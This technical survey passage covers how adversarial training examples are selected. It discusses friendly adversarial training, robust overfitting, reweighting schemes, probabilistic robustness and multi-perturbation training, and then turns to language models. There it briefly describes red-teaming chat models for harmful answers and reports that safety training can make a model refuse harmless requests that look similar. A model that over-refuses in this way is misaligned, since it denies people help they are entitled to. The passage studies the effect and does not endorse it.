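Jingfeng Zhang, Xu and colleagues proposed friendly adversarial training, which replaces the strongest attack with one that only just succeeds. The engineer sets a maximum number of PGD steps, $K$, and a number of extra steps, $\tau$. For each picture, training works as follows:

1. Run the network on the current version of the picture.
2. If the answer is still right, take another PGD step and check again.
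3. If the answer is wrong, take $\tau$ more steps and stop.
4. If the answer is still right after $K$ steps, stop there.
5. Train on the final version with the original label.

Suppose in a two-label task the loss after successive steps is 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.0. The label changes when the loss passes 0.69. Friendly training therefore uses the version with a loss of 0.9 when $\tau = 0$, and the one with a loss of 1.6 when $\tau = 1$. Ordinary adversarial training uses the last version, with a loss of 3.0.

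This procedure approximates a precise rule. Among the permitted changes that fool the network, choose the one with the smallest loss, provided that

$$\ln p_{\text{wrong}} - \ln p_{\text{correct}} \ge \rho ,$$

where $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest probability of any wrong label. The margin $\rho$ excludes mistakes that are almost ties. At $\rho = 0.7$, for example, the wrong label must be about twice as probable as the correct one.

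The training set can contain satisfying examples as well as counterexamples. If the network classifies the picture correctly at every step, it trains on the strongly altered version, and otherwise it trains on a mild failure. The theoretical argument for using mild failures is that robust accuracy counts mild and severe mistakes equally, so a mild one is enough to show that the network has failed on that picture. However, correcting a mild failure may leave a more severe one nearby.

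In friendly training, examples get stronger without a planned schedule. Early on, a few steps are enough to fool the network. As the network becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps, and Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues found that the average number rose during training. Earlier methods that moved from weak to strong attacks required someone to decide when to increase the strength. BE-ST, by contrast, mixes finished and unfinished attacks in one set. Friendly training also needs less computation than ordinary adversarial training, which always takes all $K$ steps.

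Raising $\tau$ steadily lowered clean accuracy. Robust accuracy rose at first but levelled off after about two extra steps, so the team recommends values from 0 to 3.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, a fairly large image network. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under three attacks: one-step FGSM, 20-step PGD, and C&W, which uses a different loss.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
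|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 87.30% | 56.10% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Friendly, pixel changes up to 8 | 89.34% | 65.52% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, pixel changes up to 16 | 87.00% | 65.94% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

With changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, friendly training had 2 points higher clean accuracy than ordinary training and matched it against the two stronger attacks. Doubling the permitted change eliminated the clean gain but added 4 points of accuracy under PGD. In separate tests on a smaller network, ordinary training failed when the permitted change became this large, while friendly training still worked.

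The comparison took its figures for ordinary training from an earlier paper and used networks from the end of training. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* repeated it with five runs of each method and also compared the best network saved during training. It added a stronger attack, PGD+, which runs 40 steps from each of five random starts.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD+ |
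|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last saved | Ordinary | 86.62% | 46.73% | 46.08% |
| Last saved | Friendly | 88.18% | 46.79% | 45.80% |
| Best saved | Ordinary | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| Best saved | Friendly | 89.16% | 51.24% | 46.14% |

When the best saved networks are compared, friendly training gains 2.24 points of clean accuracy but loses 5.14 points of accuracy under PGD+. It still appears to have almost no drawback when networks are compared at the end of training. The original claim that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy therefore depended partly on comparing friendly training with an ordinary network that had trained for too long.

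### Why longer training can reduce robustness

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on test pictures often peaks well before training ends. It then drops even as the loss on altered training pictures continues to improve, which they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the training schedule first cut the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) at epoch 100.

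| Dataset | Largest pixel change | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Neither lowering the learning rate more smoothly nor changing the size of the network prevented the decline. Standard remedies such as penalizing large weights or cutting patches out of the pictures worked no better than early stopping, which keeps the best network saved during training. Adding extra unlabelled pictures to the training data was the only method that sometimes did better, but its results were erratic.

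Early stopping was enough to match much of the field's apparent progress. TRADES, a method that also penalizes the network when small changes to a picture change its output, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues got 43.2% from ordinary adversarial training by stopping early. They chose the stopping point using the test set, which makes the error look slightly lower than it should, but the TRADES result depended on early stopping too. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

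One selection rule can look better than another only because it slows overfitting, and the advantage may disappear if training stops at each network's best point.

### Are hard examples or easy ones to blame?

Liu, Huang and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to hard examples. They ranked CIFAR-10 pictures by the loss on their altered versions, averaged over all epochs. They then trained a network for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 random pictures, with equal numbers from each class. Under PGD training, the easiest set caused no robust overfitting, the random set caused some, and training on the hardest set failed badly. With unaltered pictures or FGSM, even the hardest set produced a usable network.

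They saw a similar pattern when training on all the pictures. The loss on the easiest tenth fell first. Robust test accuracy declined later, while the network was beginning to fit the hardest tenth. The timing fits their explanation, but other changes in the network at that stage could also be responsible.

Liu and colleagues also estimated an upper bound on how fast each network's output could change as its input changed. The bound was about 39 times as high after training on the hardest pictures as after training on the easiest. Such bounds are loose, but a difference this large is at least consistent with the network trained on the hardest pictures being less robust. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, training on harder examples gives worse robust accuracy and that stronger attacks widen this accuracy gap.

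The three sets differed in more than difficulty. The easiest pictures looked very similar, while the hardest were more varied and included some with wrong labels. A network trained on a narrow, clean set could avoid overfitting without learning much that applies to other pictures. In similar experiments by Lee and colleagues, the 10,000 easiest pictures gave 39.56% robust accuracy and the 10,000 hardest gave 8.68%, which is worse than guessing. The full training set gave 51.80%, so the easy pictures alone were far from enough.

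Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, attribute robust overfitting to examples with a small loss. They noticed that weak attacks produce mostly small-loss examples and cause no robust overfitting, while strong attacks produce a mixture of small and large losses. To find out which part of the mixture was harmful, they left out examples in different loss ranges. Leaving out small-loss examples from the start of training stopped the overfitting, but leaving out large-loss examples from about epoch 100 did not.

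They then separated the examples whose loss was already small before the learning rate fell from those whose loss became small afterwards. The second group caused most of the overfitting. Yu and colleagues suggest that attacks become too weak as the network grows more robust, and that training on them then does harm.

Their remedy keeps every example but raises any loss that falls below a threshold. One version scales the loss up to the threshold. The other temporarily shifts the network's weights to make the small-loss examples harder, then trains from the shifted weights. They tested both on CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18.

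| Training | PGD, best | PGD, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| Multiplied loss | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| Shifted weights | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Both versions nearly eliminated the decline during training. But multiplying the loss produced a network that looked robust when tested with PGD, while AutoAttack fooled it far more often than the ordinary network. Shifting the weights did improve robustness, but this is only moderate evidence against small-loss examples in particular, because an earlier method that shifted the weights using every example also improved robustness on test pictures.

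### Can both explanations be right?

The two results can largely be reconciled, because the teams measure difficulty differently. Liu and colleagues average the loss over the whole of training, while Yu and colleagues use its current value. Suppose the loss on an altered picture is 2.5 for the first 150 epochs and 0.3 for the last 50. Its average is 1.95, so it could rank among the hard examples by the first measure, but by the end of training it counts as a small-loss example by the second. Yu and colleagues found most of the harm in examples like this, whose loss became small late in training.

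Leaving out small-loss examples also fits the idea that fitting hard examples causes the problem. If an example drops out of training whenever its loss is small, the network can't keep fitting it more closely, whether it was easy or hard at the start. This works like early stopping applied to each example separately.

A small loss does not always mean that an example is easy, either. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.22 for the correct label. With ten labels, the network can still be wrong at that probability. The remedy therefore holds back a large part of the training set. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) examined a network trained with shifted weights and found that after 200 epochs only 20% of its training examples had a loss below 0.5. The network gave the correct label an average probability of about 0.4.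 Such a network has not fitted its hard examples closely, so its success is consistent with both explanations.

Hard examples don't seem to fully explain the overfitting. If they did, leaving out large-loss examples from epoch 100 should have reduced it more clearly. Perhaps the network then memorized moderately hard examples that remained in the set. To test this directly, researchers could group pictures by both their average loss and their loss late in training, then remove one group at a time.

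### Giving more weight to pictures near the boundary

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* also blames the large number of examples that the network already handles, but its remedy is to pay more attention to pictures that are easy to attack. The method, GAIRAT, counts the PGD steps $\kappa$ during which the network keeps giving the right answer. A small count suggests that the original picture is close to the decision boundary. One of its formulas for the weight is

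$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ controls how sharply the method favours pictures near the boundary. With $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, a picture that resists for three steps gets a weight of 0.98, one that resists for five gets 0.5, and one that resists for seven gets 0.02. Every picture has equal weight for the first 30 epochs, because the boundary is not yet reliable.

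GAIRAT's results looked strong in 2020. Its best saved network reached 57.81% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 55.61% under PGD+, about 6 and 4 points above ordinary adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell by only about 1 point.

A small change to the attack removed the advantage. A classifier calculates a score for each label, then turns the scores into probabilities. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied these scores by 10 during the search. This changes the gradients that guide PGD but not which label scores highest, so the network's answer to any picture stays the same. The change probably helps the attack because PGD otherwise divides its effort among several wrong labels with similar probabilities. Multiplying the scores exaggerates the differences and directs the search towards the wrong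 label with the highest score.

Under 20-step PGD, the final GAIRAT network's accuracy fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. Under PGD+, it fell from 50.32% to 43.27%, below the 46.08% that ordinary adversarial training achieved against the version of the attack that lowered its accuracy most. Hitaj and colleagues conclude that GAIRAT gave a false sense of security, although it left the network with some real robustness.

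Liu and colleagues treat this failure as support for their view, since GAIRAT gives extra weight to examples they consider hard. The support is weak because Yu and colleagues gave extra weight to a very different group, by multiplying the loss of small-loss examples, and also produced a network that resisted PGD but not AutoAttack. The problem may come from using very unequal weights rather than from favouring the wrong examples.

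Reducing the weight of hard examples has worked better. Liu and colleagues weighted each example by the probability the network gave to its correct label under attack. In a fast form of adversarial training, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. Replacing the fixed labels with a running mixture of the label and the network's own predictions gave 51.17%, so softening the labels seems to have helped more than reweighting the examples.

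### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The 2026 experiments by Lee and colleagues mostly support the case against using the hardest examples. They ranked pictures by how often the network got them wrong during training, and they explain why attacks affect hard pictures more. For example, a two-label model might give the wrong label a probability of 0.38 for a hard picture near the boundary and 0.02 for an easy one far from it. An attack that moves both pictures by the same amount might raise these probabilities to 0.62 and 0.05.

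Lee and colleagues tested whether a network learns anything general from hard pictures by training one network with the 5,000 hardest and another without them. The first reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those pictures, and the second got almost none right. The first network could evidently fit them, which counts against a simple shortage of capacity. But part of the gap comes from choosing pictures that were difficult to classify.

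Another experiment avoids this problem by measuring accuracy on test pictures. When the team gave the 5,000 hardest training pictures random labels, robust test accuracy stayed about the same. Randomizing the labels of the 5,000 easiest lowered it. The network therefore probably learned little about resisting attacks from the hardest pictures.

Pictures that were too hard to learn under attack still helped with unaltered inputs. In ordinary training, the 10,000 hardest pictures gave 77.60% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. This explains why removing the hard pictures from adversarial training raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy.

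Lee and colleagues use label smoothing instead of deleting hard pictures, because the best number to delete depends on the dataset and the strength of the attack. Label smoothing trains the network to be less than completely certain. With ten labels, a typical setting gives the correct label a target of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Smoothing the labels of only the hardest pictures improved robust accuracy about as much as removing those pictures, and it reduced clean accuracy less. Their final method smooths each label in proportion to the picture's difficulty, so it needs no cut-off.

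Research on fairness between classes, by contrast, puts more emphasis on hard classes during training. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) aims to improve robustness for the classes on which a network does worst. It combines softened labels, which reduced overfitting, with larger weights and stronger attacks for those classes. This is compatible with the results on individual pictures, because a hard class also contains easy pictures. But if most of the hardest pictures belong to a few classes, removing those pictures could raise average robust accuracy while making those classes less robust, so an engineer should check the robustness of each class before dropping anything.

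## Can training aim between the worst case and the average?

Training can aim between the two, but the compromise protects mainly against random changes. One method ignores failures that random changes rarely cause, and it keeps nearly all the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. On photographs, however, its networks have almost no defence against an attacker who searches for failures. When pictures can change in several ways, engineers face a similar choice between training on the worst kind of change for each picture and training on every kind.

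### One scale from average to worst

Suppose a network's losses on four altered versions of one picture are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 4.0. Training on random changes lowers their mean, 1.15, while adversarial training lowers their maximum, 4.0. For $n$ losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ and an exponent $q$ of at least 1, the power mean is

$$M_q = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}.$$

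At $q = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $q$ grows it approaches the maximum. For these four losses it is 2.01 at $q = 2$ and 3.48 at $q = 10$.

The exponent $q$ controls how much each altered version of a picture influences training. When training lowers $M_q$, each version gets a weight proportional to $\ell_i^{\,q-1}$. At $q = 1$, each of the four versions has a weight of 25%. At $q = 2$, the version with a loss of 4.0 has 87% of the weight, and at $q = 10$ it has almost all of it.

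A moderate exponent spreads weight more evenly among severe failures with similar losses than a large one does. A loss of 4.0 gets 1.6 times the weight of a loss of 3.8 at $q = 10$, but 160 times the weight at $q = 100$. A moderate exponent therefore trains on all the severe failures around a picture, which could be useful because Mądry and colleagues found many distinct counterexamples with nearly equal losses around the same one.

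The exponent also determines how rare a failure must be before it has little effect on training. If one change in 10,000 gives a loss of 4 and the rest give zero, the power mean is 0.0004 at $q = 1$, 1.6 at $q = 10$ and 3.6 at $q = 100$. Friendly adversarial training also avoids the worst case, but by stopping each attack early instead of averaging over many changes.

### Training with the power mean

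Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed the power mean as a measure of robustness and as a training objective. The difficulty is calculating it over every permitted change to a picture. Random sampling works for small exponents, but for large ones the result depends on rare changes that a random sample usually misses. Their method works as follows:

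1. Start with a random permitted change to the picture.
2. Raise a number $t$ gradually from 0 to $q$. At each value, draw a new change with probability proportional to $\ell^{\,t}$, so that the search moves towards higher losses.
3. Take the geometric mean of the losses at all the changes drawn.

To see why this gives the power mean, let $z(t)$ be the average of $\ell^{\,t}$ over random changes. The slope of $\ln z(t)$ equals the average of $\ln \ell$ over the changes drawn at that value of $t$. Integrating this slope from 0 to $q$ gives $\ln z(q)$, because $z(0) = 1$, and dividing by $q$ gives $\ln M_q$. The geometric mean approximates this calculation. For pixel changes, the search works much like PGD with some added noise.

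The table gives estimated losses on CIFAR-10 for pixel changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random changes | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

Training on random changes gave the lowest loss at exponents of 1 and 10, and PGD training gave the lowest at 100 and above. Which network is more robust therefore depends on how much weight the engineer gives to rare failures.

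Even at $q = 1000$, the ordinary network's estimated loss was less than a third of its loss under PGD. The most damaging pixel changes are probably so rare that even this exponent gives them little weight, although the search may also have missed them.

The gap was much smaller when Rice and colleagues flipped, rotated, resized and cropped the pictures instead. The ordinary network's loss was 4.89 at $q = 1000$ and 5.63 for the worst change found. Training on random changes reduced that worst loss by 64%, compared with 22% for pixel changes. Random examples can cover a few settings well enough to give much of the protection of a worst-case search, but they can't cover thousands of pixel values.

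Rice and colleagues trained MNIST networks to lower the power mean itself. The network trained with $q = 1000$ had a lower average loss on random changes than a PGD-trained network (0.024 against 0.039), but a higher loss at $q = 1000$, the quantity it was trained to lower (0.68 against 0.19). PGD may be better at finding useful examples in a limited number of steps. On CIFAR-10, this kind of training was difficult because a good estimate required many samples.

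### Tolerating a small share of failures

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) replaced the exponent with a tolerance $\rho$, which is easier to interpret. A picture counts as a failure only if the network misclassifies more than a share $\rho$ of its randomly altered versions. With $\rho = 0.01$, the network must correctly classify at least 99% of them.

For losses in general, the objective is the smallest number such that at most a share $\rho$ of the losses exceed it. With the four losses above and $\rho = 0.25$, one version's loss may exceed the objective, so the objective is the second-largest loss, 0.3. It would still be 0.3 if the largest loss were 400, whereas the power mean would rise sharply.

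This objective is hard to minimize directly, so the algorithm minimizes the average of the worst share $\rho$ of losses, called the conditional value at risk:

$$\min_{\alpha}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell-\alpha)\big]\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a threshold and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random changes. For the four losses, the result is 4.0 at $\rho = 0.25$ and 2.15 at $\rho = 0.5$. It is never below the original objective, so making it small makes the original objective small too. For each picture, the algorithm

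1. draws several random permitted changes,
2. adjusts the threshold until about a share $\rho$ of the losses exceed it, and
3. updates the network to reduce the losses above the threshold.

The objective excludes the worst share $\rho$ of changes, but the algorithm trains on exactly those changes. In effect, the algorithm applies worst-case selection to a pool of random candidates. It needs no gradient search over the pixels, so it takes considerably less compute than adversarial training.

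Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, changing pixel values by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The last column gives the share of pictures that the network classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Right on 99% of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Random changes | 94.21% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
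| Power mean | 85.07% | 3.24% | 74.76% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The new method lost only about half a point of clean accuracy and did best on random changes, beating the next-best method by 5.65 points (the text gives the lead as more than six). Its lead was only 1.8 points on SVHN and 0.2 points on MNIST.

Comparing it with training on random changes is especially useful because both methods draw their examples from the same range of changes. Concentrating on the hardest changes raised the figure in the last column by more than 9 points. The number of changes drawn per picture may also have differed, so selection might not account for all of the gain.

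Under PGD attack, however, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.71%, lower than with ordinary training. It was 3.11% on SVHN and 26.03% on MNIST, compared with 44.89% and 94.45% for PGD training. A smaller tolerance improved accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy.

### Why random changes are so much weaker than attacks

Robey and colleagues also analysed a simple case with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points around its own centre, where the permitted changes fill a ball around each input. If training tolerates any fixed, nonzero share of failures up to one half, the extra error from requiring robustness shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions $d$ grows, at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If it tolerates no failures, the extra error doesn't vanish.

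In many dimensions, a random change to an input is almost parallel to the decision boundary. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. If an attacker can move the picture a distance of 1 straight towards the boundary, 99% of random changes drawn from the ball of radius 1 move it less than about 0.04 in that direction, and fewer than one in $10^{190}$ move it even 0.5. A network can therefore resist nearly all random changes to an input that is close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push it across easily.

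The analysis also suggests why clean accuracy was so high. Tolerating a 1% failure rate removes almost all of the requirement that lowers clean accuracy in adversarial training. The method that Robey and colleagues describe as overcoming the trade-off between accuracy and robustness does so partly by requiring a much weaker kind of robustness.

### When a tolerated failure is unacceptable

Tolerating some failures makes sense when changes to the input are random, the failures are mild and another check can catch them. It is unsafe when an attacker can choose the input, because they can reuse any failure they find.

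This approach also depends on the tested distribution of changes matching the changes that occur in use. Suppose an engineer tests rotations spread evenly between −10 and 10 degrees, and the network fails only above 9.8 degrees. That is 1% of the range, so the network passes with $\rho = 0.01$. But if a car's camera is mounted at 9.9 degrees, the network fails on every picture from that camera.

A small failure rate can also mean frequent errors. At a rate of 1%, a network that processes 30 camera images a second would give a wrong answer about every three seconds. The objective also doesn't depend on the size of the tolerated losses, so a slightly wrong steering angle counts the same as one that sends the car off the road. If a single such error could be fatal, the engineer needs a worst-case requirement, at least for those errors.

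### Training on several kinds of change

Protection against one kind of change often gives little protection against another, and can even make the network more vulnerable to it. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares two ways of training against several kinds of change. Both run a separate attack of each kind on every picture. The "max" strategy then trains only on the result with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them.

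*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) explains that the max strategy prepares a network for an attacker who picks the most damaging kind of attack for each picture, while the avg strategy prepares it for one who picks a kind at random. A network's error rates against these two attackers can differ widely. If three kinds of attack each fool a network on 30 of 100 pictures, its average error is 30%. Its error against an attacker who picks the most damaging kind is also 30% if all three fool it on the same pictures, but 90% if no two fool it on the same picture.

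Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some tasks no network can resist two kinds of attack at once. Suppose an input has one strong feature, either +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.02 in the label's direction. An attacker can either change every feature by up to 0.04 or make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2.

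| Classifier | No attack | Up to 0.04 per feature | Up to 2 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Adds up the weak features | 98% | 2% | 98% |

One attack makes small changes to every feature, which reverses the sum of the weak features but barely affects the strong one. The other changes the features by a total of 2, enough to flip the strong feature with almost no effect on the sum. No classifier for this task can average less than 50% error across the two attacks, so none can do better than always giving the same answer. A similar result holds for small pixel changes combined with rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh note that their model is much simpler than real data, so these limits need not apply to photographs.

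The conflict also appeared in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it was usually milder. Networks trained with the max strategy typically had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained for a single kind of attack.

The exception was MNIST with three kinds of attack, which limited each pixel's change, the total change and the straight-line distance respectively. The network seemed to resist gradient-based attacks of all three kinds, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that don't use gradients. It had learned to produce misleading gradients, so the search no longer found the strongest examples for training. Taking the worst of several attacks helps only if each attack is good at finding the worst change of its own kind.

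The max strategy finishes each kind of attack separately and then compares the results. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) improved on this search by trying one step of every kind, keeping the step that raises the loss most, and repeating from there. Against an attacker who could choose among the three kinds, their method reached 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for simpler combinations. On MNIST it reached 58.4%, compared with at most 42.1% for earlier methods. They also found that the simpler combinations could leave a network strong against some kinds of attack and weak against others, in ways that varied between datasets.

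A network that resists each kind of change separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh showed that part of the allowed pixel change together with part of the allowed rotation can be more damaging than either in full. An engineer who expects fog and camera tilt together should therefore train on pictures that have both.

### Does training on one kind of failure protect against others?

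The evidence that retraining on one kind of failure protects against other kinds is weaker than it first appears. In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, retraining on failures from one search method also helped against failures from two others. The table shows that result in the gradient-descent row, alongside the results of retraining on failures from the other two methods. In each case, the failures replaced half of a VGG-16 network's training set.

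| Source of training failures | Clean | Repeated FGSM | Gradient descent | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.547 | 0.685 | 0.483 |
| Repeated FGSM | 0.978 | 0.797 | 0.871 | 0.819 |
| Gradient descent | 0.978 | 0.836 | 0.910 | 0.797 |
| C&W | 0.991 | 0.884 | 0.918 | 0.879 |

Retraining on failures from any one method improved accuracy against all three. C&W failures gave the best results in every column, apparently with no loss of clean accuracy. But this test used only 232 pictures, so the fall from 0.991 to 0.978 is a difference of three pictures. On the full test set of 3,670, all three retrained networks lost between 0.6 and 0.8 points of clean accuracy.

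All three methods changed the camera angle and the shape of the objects, so the table shows that training with one search method also protects against failures of the same kind found by another. It doesn't show that training on unusual camera angles would help with fog or pixel changes.

The team repeated the experiment with another network, ResNet-50, and retraining protected it much less consistently. Its accuracy against the gradient-descent search after retraining was between 0.331 and 0.586. The results table lists exactly the same scores for the original ResNet-50 as for the original VGG-16, which must be a copying error. On the larger test set, the original ResNet-50 scored 0.612 against that search, so retraining may have made it worse. Comparing scores from different test sets is rough, but it casts doubt on whether the VGG-16 result generalizes.

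The study also suggests how much reusing old attacks can exaggerate robustness. The network retrained with gradient descent scored between 0.928 and 0.946 on failures made for the original VGG-16, but between 0.797 and 0.910 on failures made for the retrained network itself, although the two tests used different numbers of pictures.

Spreading out the search could have been a useful alternative. For each picture, the team tried five camera angles from a Halton sequence and kept the most confident mistake, if there was one. VGG-16's accuracy on the resulting pictures was 0.274, lower than on those from any of the three gradient-based searches. The team measured how informative these pictures were but didn't report retraining on them, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would have protected the network better.

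### Choosing counterexamples by the rule they break

*Attack logics, not outputs* selects counterexamples by checking whether the features a network detects match its final output, instead of checking the output alone. An engineer writes a rule such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", then searches for small input changes that make the network break the rule by detecting red and an octagon but not outputting "stop sign".

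Most networks have no output for "red" or "octagonal", so the method adds one for each. It trains a linear classifier to recognize each concept from the network's internal values, without changing the network. It then turns the rule into a score between 0 and 1. If the scores for red and octagonal are 0.9 and 0.8, the score for both together is the smaller, 0.8. If "stop sign" scores only 0.3, the rule scores 0.3. PGD can then search for changes that lower this score.

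A network can break a rule even when it labels a picture correctly. For example, the rule might be "if a sign is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign". After a slight change to a picture of a stop sign, the network might still label it "stop sign" but no longer detect an octagon. Ordinary adversarial training would treat this picture as a satisfying example because the label is correct. Here it is a counterexample, because labelling it a stop sign without detecting an octagon breaks the rule.

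The experiments compared retraining on rule-breaking pictures with retraining on ordinary PGD examples, both mixed with clean pictures. The F1 scores below, which combine precision and recall, are for German traffic signs altered by PGD.

| Network | No retraining | PGD examples | Rule-breaking examples | Rule-following examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.057 | 0.906 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.114 | 0.935 | 0.788 | 0.849 |
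| ResNet-8 | 0.003 | 0.667 | 0.664 | 0.609 |
| Vision transformer | 0.000 | 0.866 | 0.689 | 0.637 |
| VGG-16 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.909 |

Training on rule-breaking examples gave substantial protection against PGD, though less than training on PGD examples did. The last column is a control, in which the search changed pictures to make the network follow the rules more closely. The control examples worked nearly as well as the rule-breaking ones, and better on M3. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from training on altered pictures, whether or not they break a rule.

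The scores may also overstate robustness to new attacks. After PGD retraining, LeNet-5 scored 0.997 on both unaltered and PGD-altered MNIST digits. The equal scores suggest that the team reused attacks made for the original network.

Rule-breaking examples had a clearer purpose in another experiment, where the team pasted a small coloured rectangle into each traffic-sign picture, with a different rectangle for each class. Networks could learn to recognize the rectangle and ignore the sign. The vision transformer scored 0.132 on the original data before retraining, 0.926 after retraining on PGD examples and 0.939 after retraining on rule-breaking ones. For the other four networks, rule-breaking examples beat PGD examples by 0 to 2 points, and the largest of these gains was smaller than the variation between training runs. The team didn't retrain any network on clean pictures alone, so it's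 unclear how much of the recovery came from the altered examples.

The team also tried the method on a language model that detects security flaws in code, using rewrites that preserve what the code does. Retraining on rewrites that changed the model's answer lowered its F1 score on the original test data from 0.569 to 0.423. Retraining on rewrites that changed whether the model followed a rule gave 0.587. The gain over the original model is well within the variation between runs, but the absence of a large loss suggests that counterexamples to a rule can be less disruptive to train on than ordinary counterexamples, at least for this task.

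## Does the choice matter in the same way for language models?

Much of the pattern carries over to language models. When people try to write questions that a model will get wrong, training on all their attempts has worked better than training only on the successful ones, and adding ordinary data limits the loss of performance on other data. In safety training, a model trained on the hardest harmful requests gives fewer harmful answers, but it may also start refusing harmless requests that look similar.

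### What changes with text

With pictures, an engineer can limit how much each pixel may change and keep the original label, but words have no such scale. "The brakes are safe" and "the brakes are not safe" differ by one word and mean opposite things. "Nothing is wrong with the brakes" is worded quite differently from the first sentence but means nearly the same. Diverse selection therefore has to use a substitute for distance, such as word overlap, topic categories or a network's internal features.

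Words are discrete, so projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes small continuous changes to an input, doesn't apply directly to text. Researchers often find failures instead by asking people to try to make the model fail, or by using a second model to write the inputs.

A person or a model then has to judge whether an answer is wrong or harmful. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) compared judgements of 100 responses. Two people agreed on whether a response was unsafe 83% of the time, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time. The model was about as reliable as a second person, but either would mislabel some examples in a retraining set.

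A chat model can also answer the same request differently each time. If it gives a harmful answer in 3 of 64 tries, the request is a counterexample only some of the time.

### Questions written to defeat a model

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 741 paid question writers. Each writer read short Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions about each and marked the answers in the text. The team had trained two language models, BERT and ELECTRA, to find answers in a passage. They randomly assigned writers to write questions that BERT would get wrong, questions that ELECTRA would get wrong, or questions with no model present. Writers in the first two groups could double their pay if the model got all their questions wrong.

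The team built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the BERT passages. For each passage, the first set received every question that had defeated BERT, the second received the same number chosen at random from all five attempts to defeat it, and the third received the same number from the ordinary writers. The first set therefore contains only counterexamples for BERT, while the second can also include satisfying examples.

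They trained BERT, ELECTRA and a related model, RoBERTa, on each set. The table shows averages of their published scores, the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. The adversarial tests are three sets of questions that other researchers collected by trying to make models answer incorrectly.

| Model | Test sets | Successful attempts only | All attempts | Ordinary questions |
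|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3 adversarial | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| BERT | 12 others | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 3 adversarial | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| RoBERTa | 12 others | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
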